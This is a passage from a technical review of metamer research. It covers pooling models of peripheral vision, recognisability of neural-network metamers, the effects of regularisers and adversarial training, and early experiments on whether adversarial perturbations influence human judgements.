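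Wallis and colleagues used Freeman and Simoncelli's code to make images from 20 photographs. Ten were "scene-like", with buildings, faces, text or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with large areas of material such as grass, gravel or fur. Eight observers saw three images in succession, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The trial ended if an eye tracker detected that an observer's gaze had moved more than 1.5 degrees from the centre.

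Every observer could tell originals from synthetic versions well above chance at a scaling of about 0.5, where the V2 account predicts metamers. The critical scaling for this comparison was 0.36 for texture-like photographs (95% interval 0.29 to 0.43) and 0.22 for scene-like ones (0.18 to 0.27). Observers were much worse at telling two synthetic images apart, even when the windows were very large. The critical scalings for that comparison were therefore less certain, at 0.37 for texture-like photographs and 0.28 for scene-like ones, with overlapping intervals.

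The average critical scaling of 0.22 is close to the scaling of V1 receptive fields. But if the visual system uses the same windows for every image, their scaling can be no larger than the smallest critical scaling for any photograph. For two photographs, the fitted value was about 0.14. Even this is probably too high, because observers easily detected the synthetic versions at 0.25, the smallest scaling at which the code reliably generated images. Generating one image at that scaling took about 35 hours.

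The difference between scenes and textures was open to two objections. First, the synthetic versions of scenes matched their targets less exactly. After the researchers removed the four worst-matched scenes, the figures were 0.24 and 0.36, so poor matching does not explain the gap. Second, they had sorted the photographs partly by the results of a pilot experiment, which might have built in the difference. They therefore ran another experiment with 389 photographs that they had not selected in this way. They replaced a circular patch of each photograph, centred 6 degrees from the centre of gaze, with synthetic texture, and four observers said which of two images contained the distortion. Observers readily detected all but the smallest patches in scene-like regions, but in texture-like regions they performed close to chance even when the patch had a radius of almost 5 degrees.

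The texture model's better performance on textures is evidence against the idea that the visual system turns everything in the periphery into texture. If it did, scrambling a street sign should be as hard to notice as scrambling a brick wall. Wallis and colleagues also built a model with texture features from an artificial neural network, and it failed in the same way. They acknowledge that some unknown set of statistics might still produce metamers of every image at V2 scaling, but they guess that models also need to represent how vision groups parts of a scene into objects and surfaces. In a check made after the experiment, photographs with more junctions between edges tended to have lower critical scalings (the correlation was −0.54 for T-shaped junctions), but this result is only suggestive because there were just 20 photographs.

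The experiment undermines the V2 model as an account of how scenes look, but evidence beyond metamers also supports texture processing in V2. Wallis and colleagues cite later recordings in which texture-like features distinguished V2 neurons from V1 neurons. They also accept that texture statistics predict performance on several peripheral tasks, such as visual search and reading crowded letters. Such statistics may preserve enough information for these tasks but not enough to reproduce how a scene looks.

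### Simpler features and a much wider display

In October 2026, Broderick and colleagues published a study of two simpler features. Their luminance model averages brightness in each window. Their energy model averages brightness and also spectral energy at four orientations and six sizes, for a total of 25 numbers per window. They had expected a critical scaling of about 0.018 for luminance, based on the size of cells in the retina, and about 0.25 for energy, based on the size of receptive fields in V1.

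The researchers used 20 photographs of buildings, animals, textures and other subjects. The display measured 53.6 by 42.2 degrees, while the two earlier experiments used discs about 26 degrees across. Generating a luminance metamer at the smallest scaling took 14 days. Eight observers, all vision researchers and one of them an author, did the task in which one half of the display changes. Each completed 12,960 trials on 15 of the photographs. The researchers did not track eye movements, but each image appeared for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for observers to look around it.

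In some conditions, they started the synthesis from a different photograph instead of white noise. Only the observer who was also an author completed those conditions and the one comparing two synthetic luminance images.

| Model | Images compared | Starting image | Critical scaling | Averages kept, as a share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | synthetic and original | noise | 0.017 | 19.6% |
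| Luminance | two synthetic | noise | no estimate (chance at all scalings) | – |
| Energy | synthetic and original | noise | 0.065 | 34.7% |
| Energy | synthetic and original | photograph | 0.068 | 31.5% |
| Energy | two synthetic | photograph | 0.114 | 11.6% |
| Energy | two synthetic | noise | 0.252 | 2.6% |

In comparisons with the original, the critical scaling for luminance was about a quarter of that for energy. Windows 20 degrees from the centre of gaze would be about 0.3 degrees across for luminance and 1.3 degrees for energy. Adding the texture results from the two earlier experiments, Broderick and colleagues put the ratio of critical scaling for luminance, energy and texture at roughly 1 to 4 to 12. These ratios fit the idea that successive stages of vision extract more complex features and average them over larger areas.

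The type of comparison mattered as much as the feature. For energy, the critical scaling was about four times as large when observers compared two synthetic images as when they compared a synthetic image with an original. Even with the largest windows, observers comparing two synthetic energy images averaged only about 60% correct. For luminance, the author who served as an observer could not tell two synthetic images apart at any scaling.

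These results weaken the case for identifying a brain area from a critical scaling. The luminance estimate of 0.017 is very close to the retinal prediction. The energy estimate agrees with the V1 prediction only when both images are synthetic, which is also the comparison that led Freeman and Simoncelli to their V1 match. The estimate is about a quarter of the predicted value when synthetic images are compared with original photographs. Broderick and colleagues say they are not committed to the link with physiology, and their conclusions depend on the order of the estimates rather than their exact values.

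The strictest results also don't imply much compression. At the critical scaling found by comparing synthetic images with the originals, the energy model keeps about a third as many numbers as the image has pixels. That is certainly an overcount, because the windows overlap and some of the averages are redundant. Still, a model that discards far more can appear to match human vision if the test only compares synthetic images with each other.

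Unlike Wallis and colleagues, Broderick and colleagues found that the critical scaling varied little between photographs. But content affected how well observers performed above the critical scaling. They did best with a picture of New York buildings, whose sharp straight edges depend on the positional information that the energy model discards. With a picture of a llama, much of it cloud-like, they never exceeded 60% correct in comparisons with the original. The two groups tested different statistics, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

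### Why the choice of metamers changes the answer

By definition, the critical scaling applies to all of a model's metamers, but an experiment can test only a few. Broderick and colleagues used three per photograph at each scaling. One pair that people can tell apart is enough to show that the windows are too large, but even if every tested pair looks the same to them, they might still be able to tell an untested pair apart.

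The row of four pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose a person averages brightness over pairs of pixels, while the model averages over all four. The person's response to the original, (2, 4, 6, 8), is (3, 7). The model discards a difference that the person can see, so a good test should reject it. Now make three metamers by gradient descent:

- (1, 3, 3, 1), a noise row, becomes (4, 6, 6, 4), and the person's response is (5, 5);
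- (5, 1, 2, 4), another noise row, becomes (7, 3, 4, 6), and the response is again (5, 5);
- (6, 4, 2, 0), a row from a different photograph, becomes (8, 6, 4, 2), and the response is (7, 3).

The two metamers made from noise look the same to the person, so comparing them doesn't reveal the model's fault. The fault appears when the person compares either one with the original or with the metamer made from a photograph.

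Real windows contain many more pixels, and noise averages out over any sizeable region, so images that start from noise tend to resemble each other even in respects that the model doesn't control. When synthesis starts from a photograph, some of the structure that people are good at seeing survives. In Broderick and colleagues' images, faint lines between tiles and traces of power lines remained in the corners, and the author-observer used such features to tell two synthetic images apart. They think this is why critical scaling for these comparisons dropped from 0.252 to 0.114 when synthesis started from photographs instead of noise. When a synthetic image was compared with the original photograph, the starting image made almost no difference, because images made from noise already differed visibly from the photograph.

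The type of comparison matters less for more complex features. The ratio between the two critical scalings was effectively infinite for luminance, about four for energy and less than two for texture. Broderick and colleagues suggest that texture statistics may belong to a later stage of vision, after which there are fewer opportunities to lose a difference between two images, or that texture metamers made from noise may be more varied in ways that people can see.

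One visible difference is enough to reject a scaling, so the smallest estimate across comparisons and starting images is the most informative. For energy, 0.065 is therefore a better figure than 0.252. Even the smallest estimate is an upper limit, because a better choice of metamers could lower it. Wallis and colleagues changed the comparison and found that Freeman and Simoncelli's 0.48 for texture is too high for photographs in general.

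### Robust networks and the corner of the eye

The models discussed so far were designed to imitate peripheral vision. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether an adversarially trained network, which has no periphery, also discards information similar to what human peripheral vision discards.

They used two versions of ResNet50, one trained normally and one adversarially. For each of almost 900 photographs in nine classes, they made one image per network by changing noise until the network's activations at its second-to-last layer matched those for the photograph. For comparison, they made *texforms*, images from a version of Freeman and Simoncelli's texture model with its centre of gaze placed outside the picture. They adjusted the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust network's images,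 according to an automatic measure of image similarity.

Twelve students who knew nothing about metamers or adversarial images viewed pictures 6.7 degrees wide, placed 5 to 30 degrees from the centre of gaze. In one task, they picked the odd one out of three pictures, each shown for 100 milliseconds in the periphery. In the other, they saw a picture at the centre, then chose which of two peripheral pictures matched it.

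Participants could tell the ordinary network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every distance. With the robust network's images, performance fell steadily with distance and was close to chance by about 30 degrees. Performance on texforms fell in a very similar way. The robust network also classified texforms correctly nearly twice as often as the ordinary network.

Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks capture something of peripheral processing, and suggest that the loss of detail in the periphery may help make human vision robust. The similar curves are weaker evidence than a match in critical scaling would be. Each synthetic image was the same wherever it appeared, so the experiment did not test whether the network's losses grow with eccentricity as human losses do. Many distortions of fine detail also become harder to see farther from the centre of gaze, so blurred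 photographs might have produced similar curves, but the experiment did not include them or any other simple control. Participants could barely tell apart two of the ordinary network's synthetic images, although neither looked anything like the original, which again shows how little a comparison between synthetic images can reveal.

### Scenes generated from where people looked

All these experiments kept people's gaze still, but people normally look around a scene and remember what they have seen. *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetamerGen, a system that generates a whole scene from the places where a viewer looked. It adapts Stable Diffusion, a program that produces images by removing noise step by step. The program receives detailed features from the patches the viewer looked at directly and features from a blurred version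 of the whole scene.

In the main experiment, 45 participants each did 300 trials. They looked freely at a photograph until they had made 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 fixations (pauses between eye movements). The screen then went blank for five seconds while MetamerGen generated its version of the photograph. A second image, either the original or the generated one, appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants said whether it was the same as the first. They answered "same" to 29.4% of the generated images. Another 12 participants saw images generated from randomly chosen locations and answered "same" to 27.7%. The difference was not statistically significant.

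The blurred scene seems to account for most of the "same" answers. In a further experiment, 10 participants answered "same" 54.5% of the time for the full system's images, 45.8% for images made from the blurred scene alone, and 8.4% for images made from the fixated patches alone.

The full system's success rate rose from 29.4% to 54.5% between the two experiments, although the system was identical in both. Raina and colleagues think the obviously wrong images made from fixated patches led participants to answer "same" despite larger differences. Such shifts are the usual reason for avoiding same-or-different questions, and they mean neither percentage is a fixed property of the images.

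Their definition of a "scene metamer" is much looser than the one used in the pooling experiments. It covers any generated image that a participant judges the same as a scene they saw five seconds earlier, even though the same person might easily tell the two apart side by side. Similarity in pixel values did not predict which images participants would judge the same. The best predictor was DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, but the eight measures in the final statistical model together explained only 3.9% of the variation in participants' answers.

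## Can people recognise a neural network's metamers?

The designers of pooling models chose the features by hand, so they knew what each model would discard before they made any images. A network trained to classify objects learns its features instead, and one way to find out what it discards is to make its metamers and show them to people. People can usually recognise metamers from a network's early stages, but those from the last stages of an ordinary network mostly look like noise.

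Feather, Durango and colleagues reported this pattern for both image and speech networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). In a much larger 2023 study, Feather and colleagues tested dozens of networks and also looked for changes that make metamers easier to recognise.

### Making a metamer

The experimenter picks a photograph as the reference, picks a stage of the network, and records the activations A that the photograph produces there. The search starts from a different image, a field of random pixel values close to mid-grey, which produces activations A′. The mismatch between the two is

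‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. Gradient descent on the pixels then reduces the mismatch. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps for each metamer. They limited the length of each step to 1 at first and halved the limit every 3,000 steps, so the last steps were at most 1/128 long.

A two-pixel example shows what such a search can reveal. Suppose that the two pixel values are equal in every natural image, and that a person calls an image "bright" if they add up to more than 4 and "dim" otherwise. A network has learned to double the first value and ignore the second. This equals the person's total for every natural image, so testing the network on natural images would reveal no difference. The reference image is (3, 3), for which the network's response is 6. The search starts from the noise image (1, 0), for which the response is 2. Gradient descent raises the first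 value to 3 and leaves the second alone, because changing it wouldn't affect the mismatch. The resulting metamer, (3, 0), also gives a network response of 6, but the person's total is only 3, so the person calls it dim.

In this example, the value that the network ignores stays as it was in the noise. The same tends to happen in real networks, although they are not linear, so the metamers of a network that ignores a lot look noisy.

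A ReLU, a common operation in networks, replaces every negative number with zero. If a unit's input rises from −2 to −1, its output stays at zero, so the gradient is zero and doesn't guide the search to keep raising the input, even if the reference produces an output of 3. A noise image leaves many units in this state. At the stage they were trying to match, Feather and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient as if the output always rose with the input.

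To judge whether a match was close enough, Feather and colleagues used two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio,

10 log₁₀ (Σx² / Σ(x − y)²) decibels,

where x stands for the reference's activations and y for the other image's. If the reference produces (3, 4) and the metamer (3.1, 4), the ratio is 25/0.01, or about 34 decibels. A different photograph that produces (4, 3) scores only 11. The researchers calculated all three measures for a million random pairs of training images, and threw out any metamer that fell within the range of the random pairs on any measure. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the reference. Very few images passed the first check and failed the second.

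### A 16-way choice

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and knife. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then a grid of 16 icons from which they chose the category. Feather and colleagues asked people to recognise images rather than tell them apart, so that a network would not fail merely for discarding details that don't matter for naming. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or one metamer, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering its original. The 12 experiments had about 20 people each. The researchers kept the data of 270 people, who had all answered at least 15 of 16 easy trials correctly when shown the icons themselves.

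The first experiment tested five networks trained on ImageNet. At the time they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of how well networks predict activity in the visual cortex. For all five, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance (one in sixteen) by the last stages. The networks classified the metamers as well as they classified the photographs.

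A second experiment gave the same result for five networks trained on larger collections of images. The five included CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, and the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. The older networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture.

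People's wrong answers to late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern, which suggests that they were guessing rather than, say, seeing cats in the metamers of dogs. A poor search for metamers doesn't seem to explain why people failed to recognise them. The activations usually matched with a correlation close to 1, and small differences in how well they matched did not predict which metamers people recognised. Other ways of running the search changed how the images looked, but recognition remained poor.

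Training on labels is an obvious possible cause, because a network trained this way need not keep information that doesn't help to predict them. Jacobsen and colleagues had blamed the usual measure of classification error on these grounds. Feather and colleagues tested four *self-supervised* networks, which learn without labels. Training pushes such networks to produce similar activations for different versions of one photograph, such as two crops of it, and in most cases to produce different activations for different photographs. Metamers from the intermediate stages of some of these networks were a little easier to recognise, but recognition still fell almost to chance by the final stage. The problem can therefore arise without labels. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that networks just need more training in invariance, since this method already trains them to be invariant to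 certain changes.

Another possible explanation was that ordinary networks rely more on texture than on shape when they classify images, whereas people do the opposite. Stylized ImageNet repaints each ImageNet photograph in the style of another picture, so that texture no longer reveals the class. Networks trained on it rely more on shape, but people found their metamers just as hard to recognise as those of standard networks. HMAX, an older model of the visual cortex with a largely hand-designed structure, gave similar results, so the problem is not confined to modern deep learning.

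### Two changes that helped

Adversarial training made the largest difference. People recognised the late-stage metamers of all five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison more often than those of the standard versions. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit depends on choosing perturbations that fool the network. The improvement was not guaranteed, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people ignore, and does not directly address changes that the network ignores but people notice.

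Despite the improvement, late-stage metamers from every network remained harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues point out that the task makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are. With only 16 options, even a badly distorted picture can contain enough clues for people to beat chance.

The second change reduced *aliasing*. Networks repeatedly shrink their internal maps of the image, often by keeping only every second value. This turns a row of fine stripes, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), into (1, 1, 1), the same result as for a plain white row. If the stripes shift by one pixel, the result is (0, 0, 0), the same as for a black row. Blurring before shrinking avoids this, because both sets of stripes then become a uniform mid-grey, which is also how they look to a person standing too far away to resolve them.

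Feather and colleagues added such blurring to AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012, and called the result LowpassAlexNet. Metamers from its intermediate stages were much easier to recognise than AlexNet's, but those from its final stages were hardly any easier. Aliasing therefore explains some of the mismatch in the intermediate stages but very little of it in the final ones.

### Robustness and brain scores are poor guides

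People recognised far more of LowpassAlexNet's metamers than of VOneAlexNet's, although the two networks are equally robust. VOneAlexNet has a fixed first stage modelled on V1 and was trained with noise added to that stage's responses.

Across 26 image networks, robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers had a correlation of 0.73. Most of this came from the gap between networks with adversarial training and those without. To test whether greater robustness brings more recognisable metamers among adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues took 25 of them from a public robustness benchmark. These networks varied widely on both measures, but the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). With so few networks, a weak relationship could easily go undetected, but a strong one is unlikely. The researchers conclude that something about adversarial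 training other than the robustness it produces makes metamers recognisable.

Another kind of robustness, the ability to handle pictures unlike the training photographs, such as silhouettes and line drawings, predicted no better how well people recognised a network's metamers. On two benchmarks of this ability, which tends to be strongest in networks trained on very large collections, the correlations with metamer recognition were −0.16 and −0.17.

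Neuroscientists often judge a network by how well it predicts the activity of neurons. Brain-Score, a widely used set of such tests, uses recordings from macaques' V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. For each area, Feather and colleagues found the stage of each network that best predicted the recordings, then compared its score with how well people recognised metamers from that stage. The correlations for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex were modest, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Measurement noise can't explain this, since the correlation for the inferior temporal cortex could have reached about 0.92 despite the noise.

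The two-pixel example suggests how a network can predict the brain well and still fail the metamer test. The two values are always equal in natural images, so doubling the first always gives the person's total. The network and the person differ only on images with unequal values, such as (3, 0). Brain-Score relies mostly on how well a weighted combination of a network's activations fits recorded responses, so it can miss differences that don't appear on the test images.

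Experiments on hearing gave similar results, so the mismatch is not limited to vision. Participants heard two seconds of speech, or a metamer of it, and picked the word in the middle from 793 options. Both networks began with a model of the inner ear, which splits sound into frequency bands, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Adversarial training helped again, and it helped more when the perturbations altered the output of the inner-ear model than when they altered the raw sound wave. A limit on perturbation size may be closer to what listeners notice if it is measured after the ear's processing. Across the auditory cortex as a whole, how well a network predicted brain scans of people listening to natural sounds was unrelated to how recognisable its metamers were (a correlation of −0.06). In the region most responsive to speech, the correlation was 0.58, but this was not significant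 after correction.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

If all networks ignored the same things and people ignored different ones, one network should recognise another's metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same kind of data. The others generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 or from self-supervised networks. In the 2019 experiments, recognition by other networks had dropped at roughly the same depth as recognition by people.

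Across 219 stages of image networks, people mostly recognised metamers from the same stages as other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is *idiosyncratic*, meaning specific to that network rather than determined by the task or shared by networks in general.

Suppose a second network in the two-pixel case has learned to double the second value and ignore the first. It also agrees with the person on every natural image. Given the first network's metamer (3, 0), it responds with 0 and classifies the image as dim, as the person does. The first network likewise classifies the second's metamer (0, 3) as dim. Many different solutions fit the natural images, and each network learns one of them.

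Adversarial training seems to remove some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances. After the training, a network's metamers were easier for both people and other networks to recognise. If the training had added new idiosyncratic invariances, the metamers should have been harder for other networks to recognise.

One objection is that these results may not show a difference between humans and machines, because each person might also have private invariances. A metamer of one person's visual system would then look like noise to everybody else. Nobody can check this directly, because making metamers requires access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both make a network's invariances less idiosyncratic, so a system that recognises objects need not have many private ones. People could therefore lack such invariances,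 but this argument doesn't establish that they do.

If the unrecognisable part of a metamer comes from one network's peculiarities, matching several networks at once should remove it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with groups of three or four networks. The search took ten steps towards matching each network in turn, for 40,000 steps in total. They matched stages 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

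Groups of convolutional networks, with or without adversarial training, produced recognisable metamers even at the 80% stage, but groups of ordinary transformers did not. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues say these differences arise because convolutional filters work on small neighbourhoods of the image, as early human vision does, while transformers combine information from the whole image.

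The evidence for that is thin, because no human participants took part. The study judged whether an image was "recognisable" by whether about 25 other networks labelled it correctly, and the rest of the evidence came from automatic measures of image quality. Using networks as stand-ins for people is reasonable on average, given the close agreement that Feather and colleagues found. But Lukas and colleagues themselves note that networks can misclassify slightly unusual images that people identify easily. The natural-looking images from robust transformers may be among these, and a short experiment with people would settle the question.

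A group of networks can also do better than a single network just by preserving more of the image, whether or not the group is humanlike. The two networks in the two-pixel example preserve both values between them, so the only image that matches both is (3, 3). The pair passes the test because it discards nothing, like a model that copies its input. Most early stages of networks pass for nearly the same reason, and their metamers closely resemble the original photograph. A late stage whose metamers look different from the original but still show a dog is much more impressive, but a recognition task alone does not distinguish the two cases. The transformer groups failed, so adding networks is not always enough. For the convolutional groups, it is unclear how much of the success comes from shared invariances and how much from keeping more of the picture.

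Failing the test also has a limited meaning. It shows that a model's features can't account for people's recognition on their own, but people may still have those features along with others. For example, speech metamers made from averages over time are unintelligible, yet listeners use such averages when they hear sounds like rain.

### How much depends on the search

Each stage of a network has an enormous number of metamers for each photograph, and the search finds one of them. Computer scientists had been reconstructing images from network activations for years before Feather and colleagues' experiments, and many of the pictures looked quite natural. The difference between those pictures and Feather and colleagues' metamers comes largely from *regularisation*, an extra term in the search that favours images with some desired property. A common choice penalises differences between neighbouring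 pixels, which makes the result smooth.

The two-pixel network shows the problem with this. If we add a penalty on the difference between the two values, the search that produced (3, 0) now produces (3, 3). The person calls it bright, so the network appears to pass. But the network's output still doesn't depend on the second value, which is 3 only because of the penalty.

Feather and colleagues left regularisers out of their main experiments for this reason, but they measured the effect of adding one to the search for an ordinary AlexNet's metamers. People recognised more of the images made with the regulariser than without it, but fewer than they recognised from an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far fewer than they recognised among photographs. The regulariser also makes it harder to match the network's response. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 images met the criteria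 for a metamer at AlexNet's first stage.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), argue that the choice of regulariser is the main reason earlier researchers disagreed about whether late stages share human invariances. They compared a search with no regulariser, one that favoured natural-looking images, and one they call adversarial, which sought an image that matched the reference in the network but looked as different from it as possible to people. Since no one can calculate a person's response, they used LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look, which comes from a network tuned to human judgements.

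Each network's score was the percentage of its images that were closer in LPIPS distance to the reference than to the noise the search started from.

| Network | Training | No regulariser | Natural-looking | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | ordinary | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | adversarial | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| ResNet18, small photographs | ordinary | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| ResNet18, small photographs | adversarial | 63 | 79 | 0 |
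| InceptionV3, small photographs | adversarial | 23 | 65 | 3 |

Ordinary networks that score zero without the natural-looking search score somewhat higher with it, and the gap between the last two networks narrows from 40 points to 14. The adversarial search brings almost every network close to zero. Nanda and colleagues conclude that comparisons between networks should use no regulariser, because the natural-looking one inflates scores and the adversarial one makes nearly every network fail.

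The scores are rough because different versions of LPIPS gave very different values, with a standard deviation of about 35 points for the adversarially trained ResNet50. The near-zero scores in the last column are also somewhat suspect, because the researchers used LPIPS both to push the images away from the reference and to measure how far away they were. They surveyed people only about images made without a regulariser.

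In those surveys, people saw a metamer and said whether it looked more like the reference or the starting noise. They chose the reference for 99.5% of the images from the adversarially trained ResNet50 and 5% of those from the ordinary one. LPIPS ranked the networks in a similar order but rated only 54% of the robust network's metamers as closer to the reference. People also matched 97% of the robust network's metamers to the right photograph out of three similar ones. These figures look much better than Feather and colleagues' finding that such metamers are not fully recognisable, but the tasks were easier. People can match a blurry shape with roughly the right colours to a photograph on the same screen, but they may not be able to name the object without one.

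Nanda and colleagues also looked for features of training that improve the unregularised score. On small photographs, a self-supervised network trained with adversarial perturbations did best, at least in the early and middle parts of training. Feather and colleagues had found that self-supervision did not solve the problem, but their self-supervised networks had no adversarial training.

Searching for natural-looking pictures is reasonable if the question is which ordinary pictures a network would confuse, since a network that only processes photographs may never receive anything like (3, 0). But someone testing whether a network has human invariances can't let the search supply the parts of the picture that the network ignores.

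Even without a regulariser, gradient descent may find some kinds of metamer more readily than others, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. This can't explain why people fail to recognise the images, because people who share a network's invariances should recognise all its metamers, however they were chosen. But if the search finds idiosyncratic metamers more often in one network than in another, the first network will look worse than it should in a comparison. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect this but can't rule it out.

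### Looking for the farthest image

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for invariances with a different method, called Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), which deliberately looks for images as far as possible from the reference. A metamer has to reproduce all the activations at a stage, but SnS tries to preserve only the response of a single unit, usually one in the final layer that represents a class such as "cup".

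A separate network, the generator, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search begins with random lists and makes a picture from each. It then measures how much the class unit's response has changed, which should be small, and how far the picture is from the reference at some chosen stage, which should be large. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the lists that do best on both measures and varies them to make the next batch. The method needs no gradients, so it could in principle work on neurons in a living brain.

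SnS pushed images away from the reference in pixel space for 77 class units of an adversarially trained ResNet50. The average L2 distance was 271, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That is well above the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, and the largest possible distance between two images of that size is about 388. However, the units' responses fell by 34% on average, so "invariant" has a weaker meaning here than it does for metamers.

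When the search targeted the pixels, it mostly changed brightness and contrast. When it targeted a middle stage, it changed texture and colour, and when it targeted a late stage, it tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then sorted images from an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet50 into 12 categories. They recognised more of the robust network's images whichever stage the search pushed on, which agrees with the metamer results. But this advantage shrank as the search moved from the pixels to later stages, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with an L2 budget gives a network humanlike tolerance for low-level changes such as contrast, but does much less for changes in the object itself.

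This does not contradict the finding that an ordinary network's metamers get worse with depth, because a metamer must preserve the activations at the chosen stage, whereas SnS must change them. The conclusion may not extend to other kinds of adversarial training. When the researchers used a network trained with an L-infinity budget, other networks trained the same way still recognised the images well, or recognised them better, as the search targeted later stages.

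The generator learned from natural images and can only produce the kinds of picture it learned to make, so it acts as a built-in regulariser. Tausani and colleagues noticed that the ordinary network's images lacked the fine noisy patterns that usually appear in pictures made to excite its units. SnS, by Nanda and colleagues' argument, probably makes both networks look more humanlike than they are. Comparing the two networks is safer because both used the same generator.

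### Newer vision models

Metamer experiments with human participants have not kept up with new network designs. The newest designs that Feather and colleagues tested with people in 2023 were CLIP and the vision transformer. Lukas and colleagues added several later transformers, but without human participants. Tausani and colleagues applied SnS to a vision transformer with 87 million parameters and listed larger models as future work. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses metamers to study networks outside vision.

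By late 2026 many vision systems were built on large general-purpose networks such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can recognise metamers of any of these networks, or of the leading commercial models that take both images and text. Outsiders could not easily run the test on the commercial models because they don't have the weights or internal activations.

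The closest thing to evidence comes from MetamerGen, which generates scenes from the places where a viewer looked. Its image generator, Stable Diffusion, works from the photograph's DINOv2 features, and Raina and colleagues also trained a version that used CLIP features. The DINOv2 images resembled the original photographs more closely. When the researchers supplied a sharper version of the scene, the DINOv2 images improved substantially, but the CLIP images barely changed. This suggests that DINOv2 keeps more visual detail than CLIP. It is only weak evidence about whether people would recognise DINOv2's metamers, because Stable Diffusion fills in whatever the features leave out with natural-looking content, and no one checked that the finished images reproduced the original activations.

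## Do perturbations that fool ordinary networks also influence people?

People often lack a network's invariances, but they might still share some of its sensitivities. Experiments have found that adversarial perturbations push people's answers slightly toward the network's, though researchers had assumed for several years that people were immune. They have since disagreed about how much the effect matters.

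It helps to keep three claims apart:

- people notice the perturbation, meaning that they can tell an altered picture from an untouched one;
- the perturbation biases a forced choice, meaning that people who must pick between two answers pick the network's more often than chance would predict;
- the perturbation changes what people see, so that a picture of a vase looks like a picture of a cat.

Evidence that people notice a perturbation is not evidence that it changes which label they choose, and neither is evidence that they see a different object. People easily notice random speckle on a photograph of a vase, but it gives them no reason to say "cat". Someone can also lean towards "cat" in a forced choice while seeing only a vase.

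### How visible the usual budgets are

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people about photographs of birds. Participants first saw an unaltered picture beside one perturbed with a budget of 8 (on the scale from 0 to 255), then another pair with a budget of 1, to warn them that the change could be hard to spot. Each person then judged 50 pictures, one at a time, as perturbed or not. These were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

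People almost always missed the perturbation at a budget of 1 and did poorly at 2. They spotted it more than half the time at 4 and over 80% of the time at 8, which researchers commonly use to test networks. The networks failed at much smaller budgets, and a budget of 1 cut an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy on the birds from 73.7% to 0.15%.

Casual viewers would probably notice less, because these participants knew what to look for and saw each bird five times. The survey's yes-or-no question also has the same weakness as "same or different?". Still, the survey gives a rough scale for the experiments below. Their budgets range from 2, which most people overlook, to 40, which is far above anything in the survey.

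### Errors after a glimpse

Experimenters have to compute perturbations on networks and hope that they transfer to people, because nobody can run gradient descent on a human brain. Perturbations often transfer from one network to another, especially if they fool several networks at once. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues therefore computed each perturbation against ten networks together. They gave each network an initial layer that blurred the picture as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre of gaze.

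The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons. Depending on the session, the choice was cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Some pictures were clean. Others had a perturbation with a budget of 32 that pushed the networks towards the wrong one of the two answers. A third set had the same kind of perturbation, which the researchers turned upside down before adding it.

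A four-pixel example shows why the flipped perturbation is a useful control. Suppose a small change to a picture changes a network's "dog" score by the weighted sum of the pixel changes, with weights (1, −1, 1, 1). If each pixel can change by at most 2, the most effective perturbation is (2, −2, 2, 2), which raises the score by 8. Flipping it end to end gives (2, 2, −2, 2), which changes the score by 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. The two perturbations are the same size on both the L-infinity and L2 measures, but only the original raises the score. If people made more errors simply because of the added clutter, both versions should increase their errors equally.

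Elsayed and colleagues tested this control on two networks they had not used to make the images. The unflipped perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the condition, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

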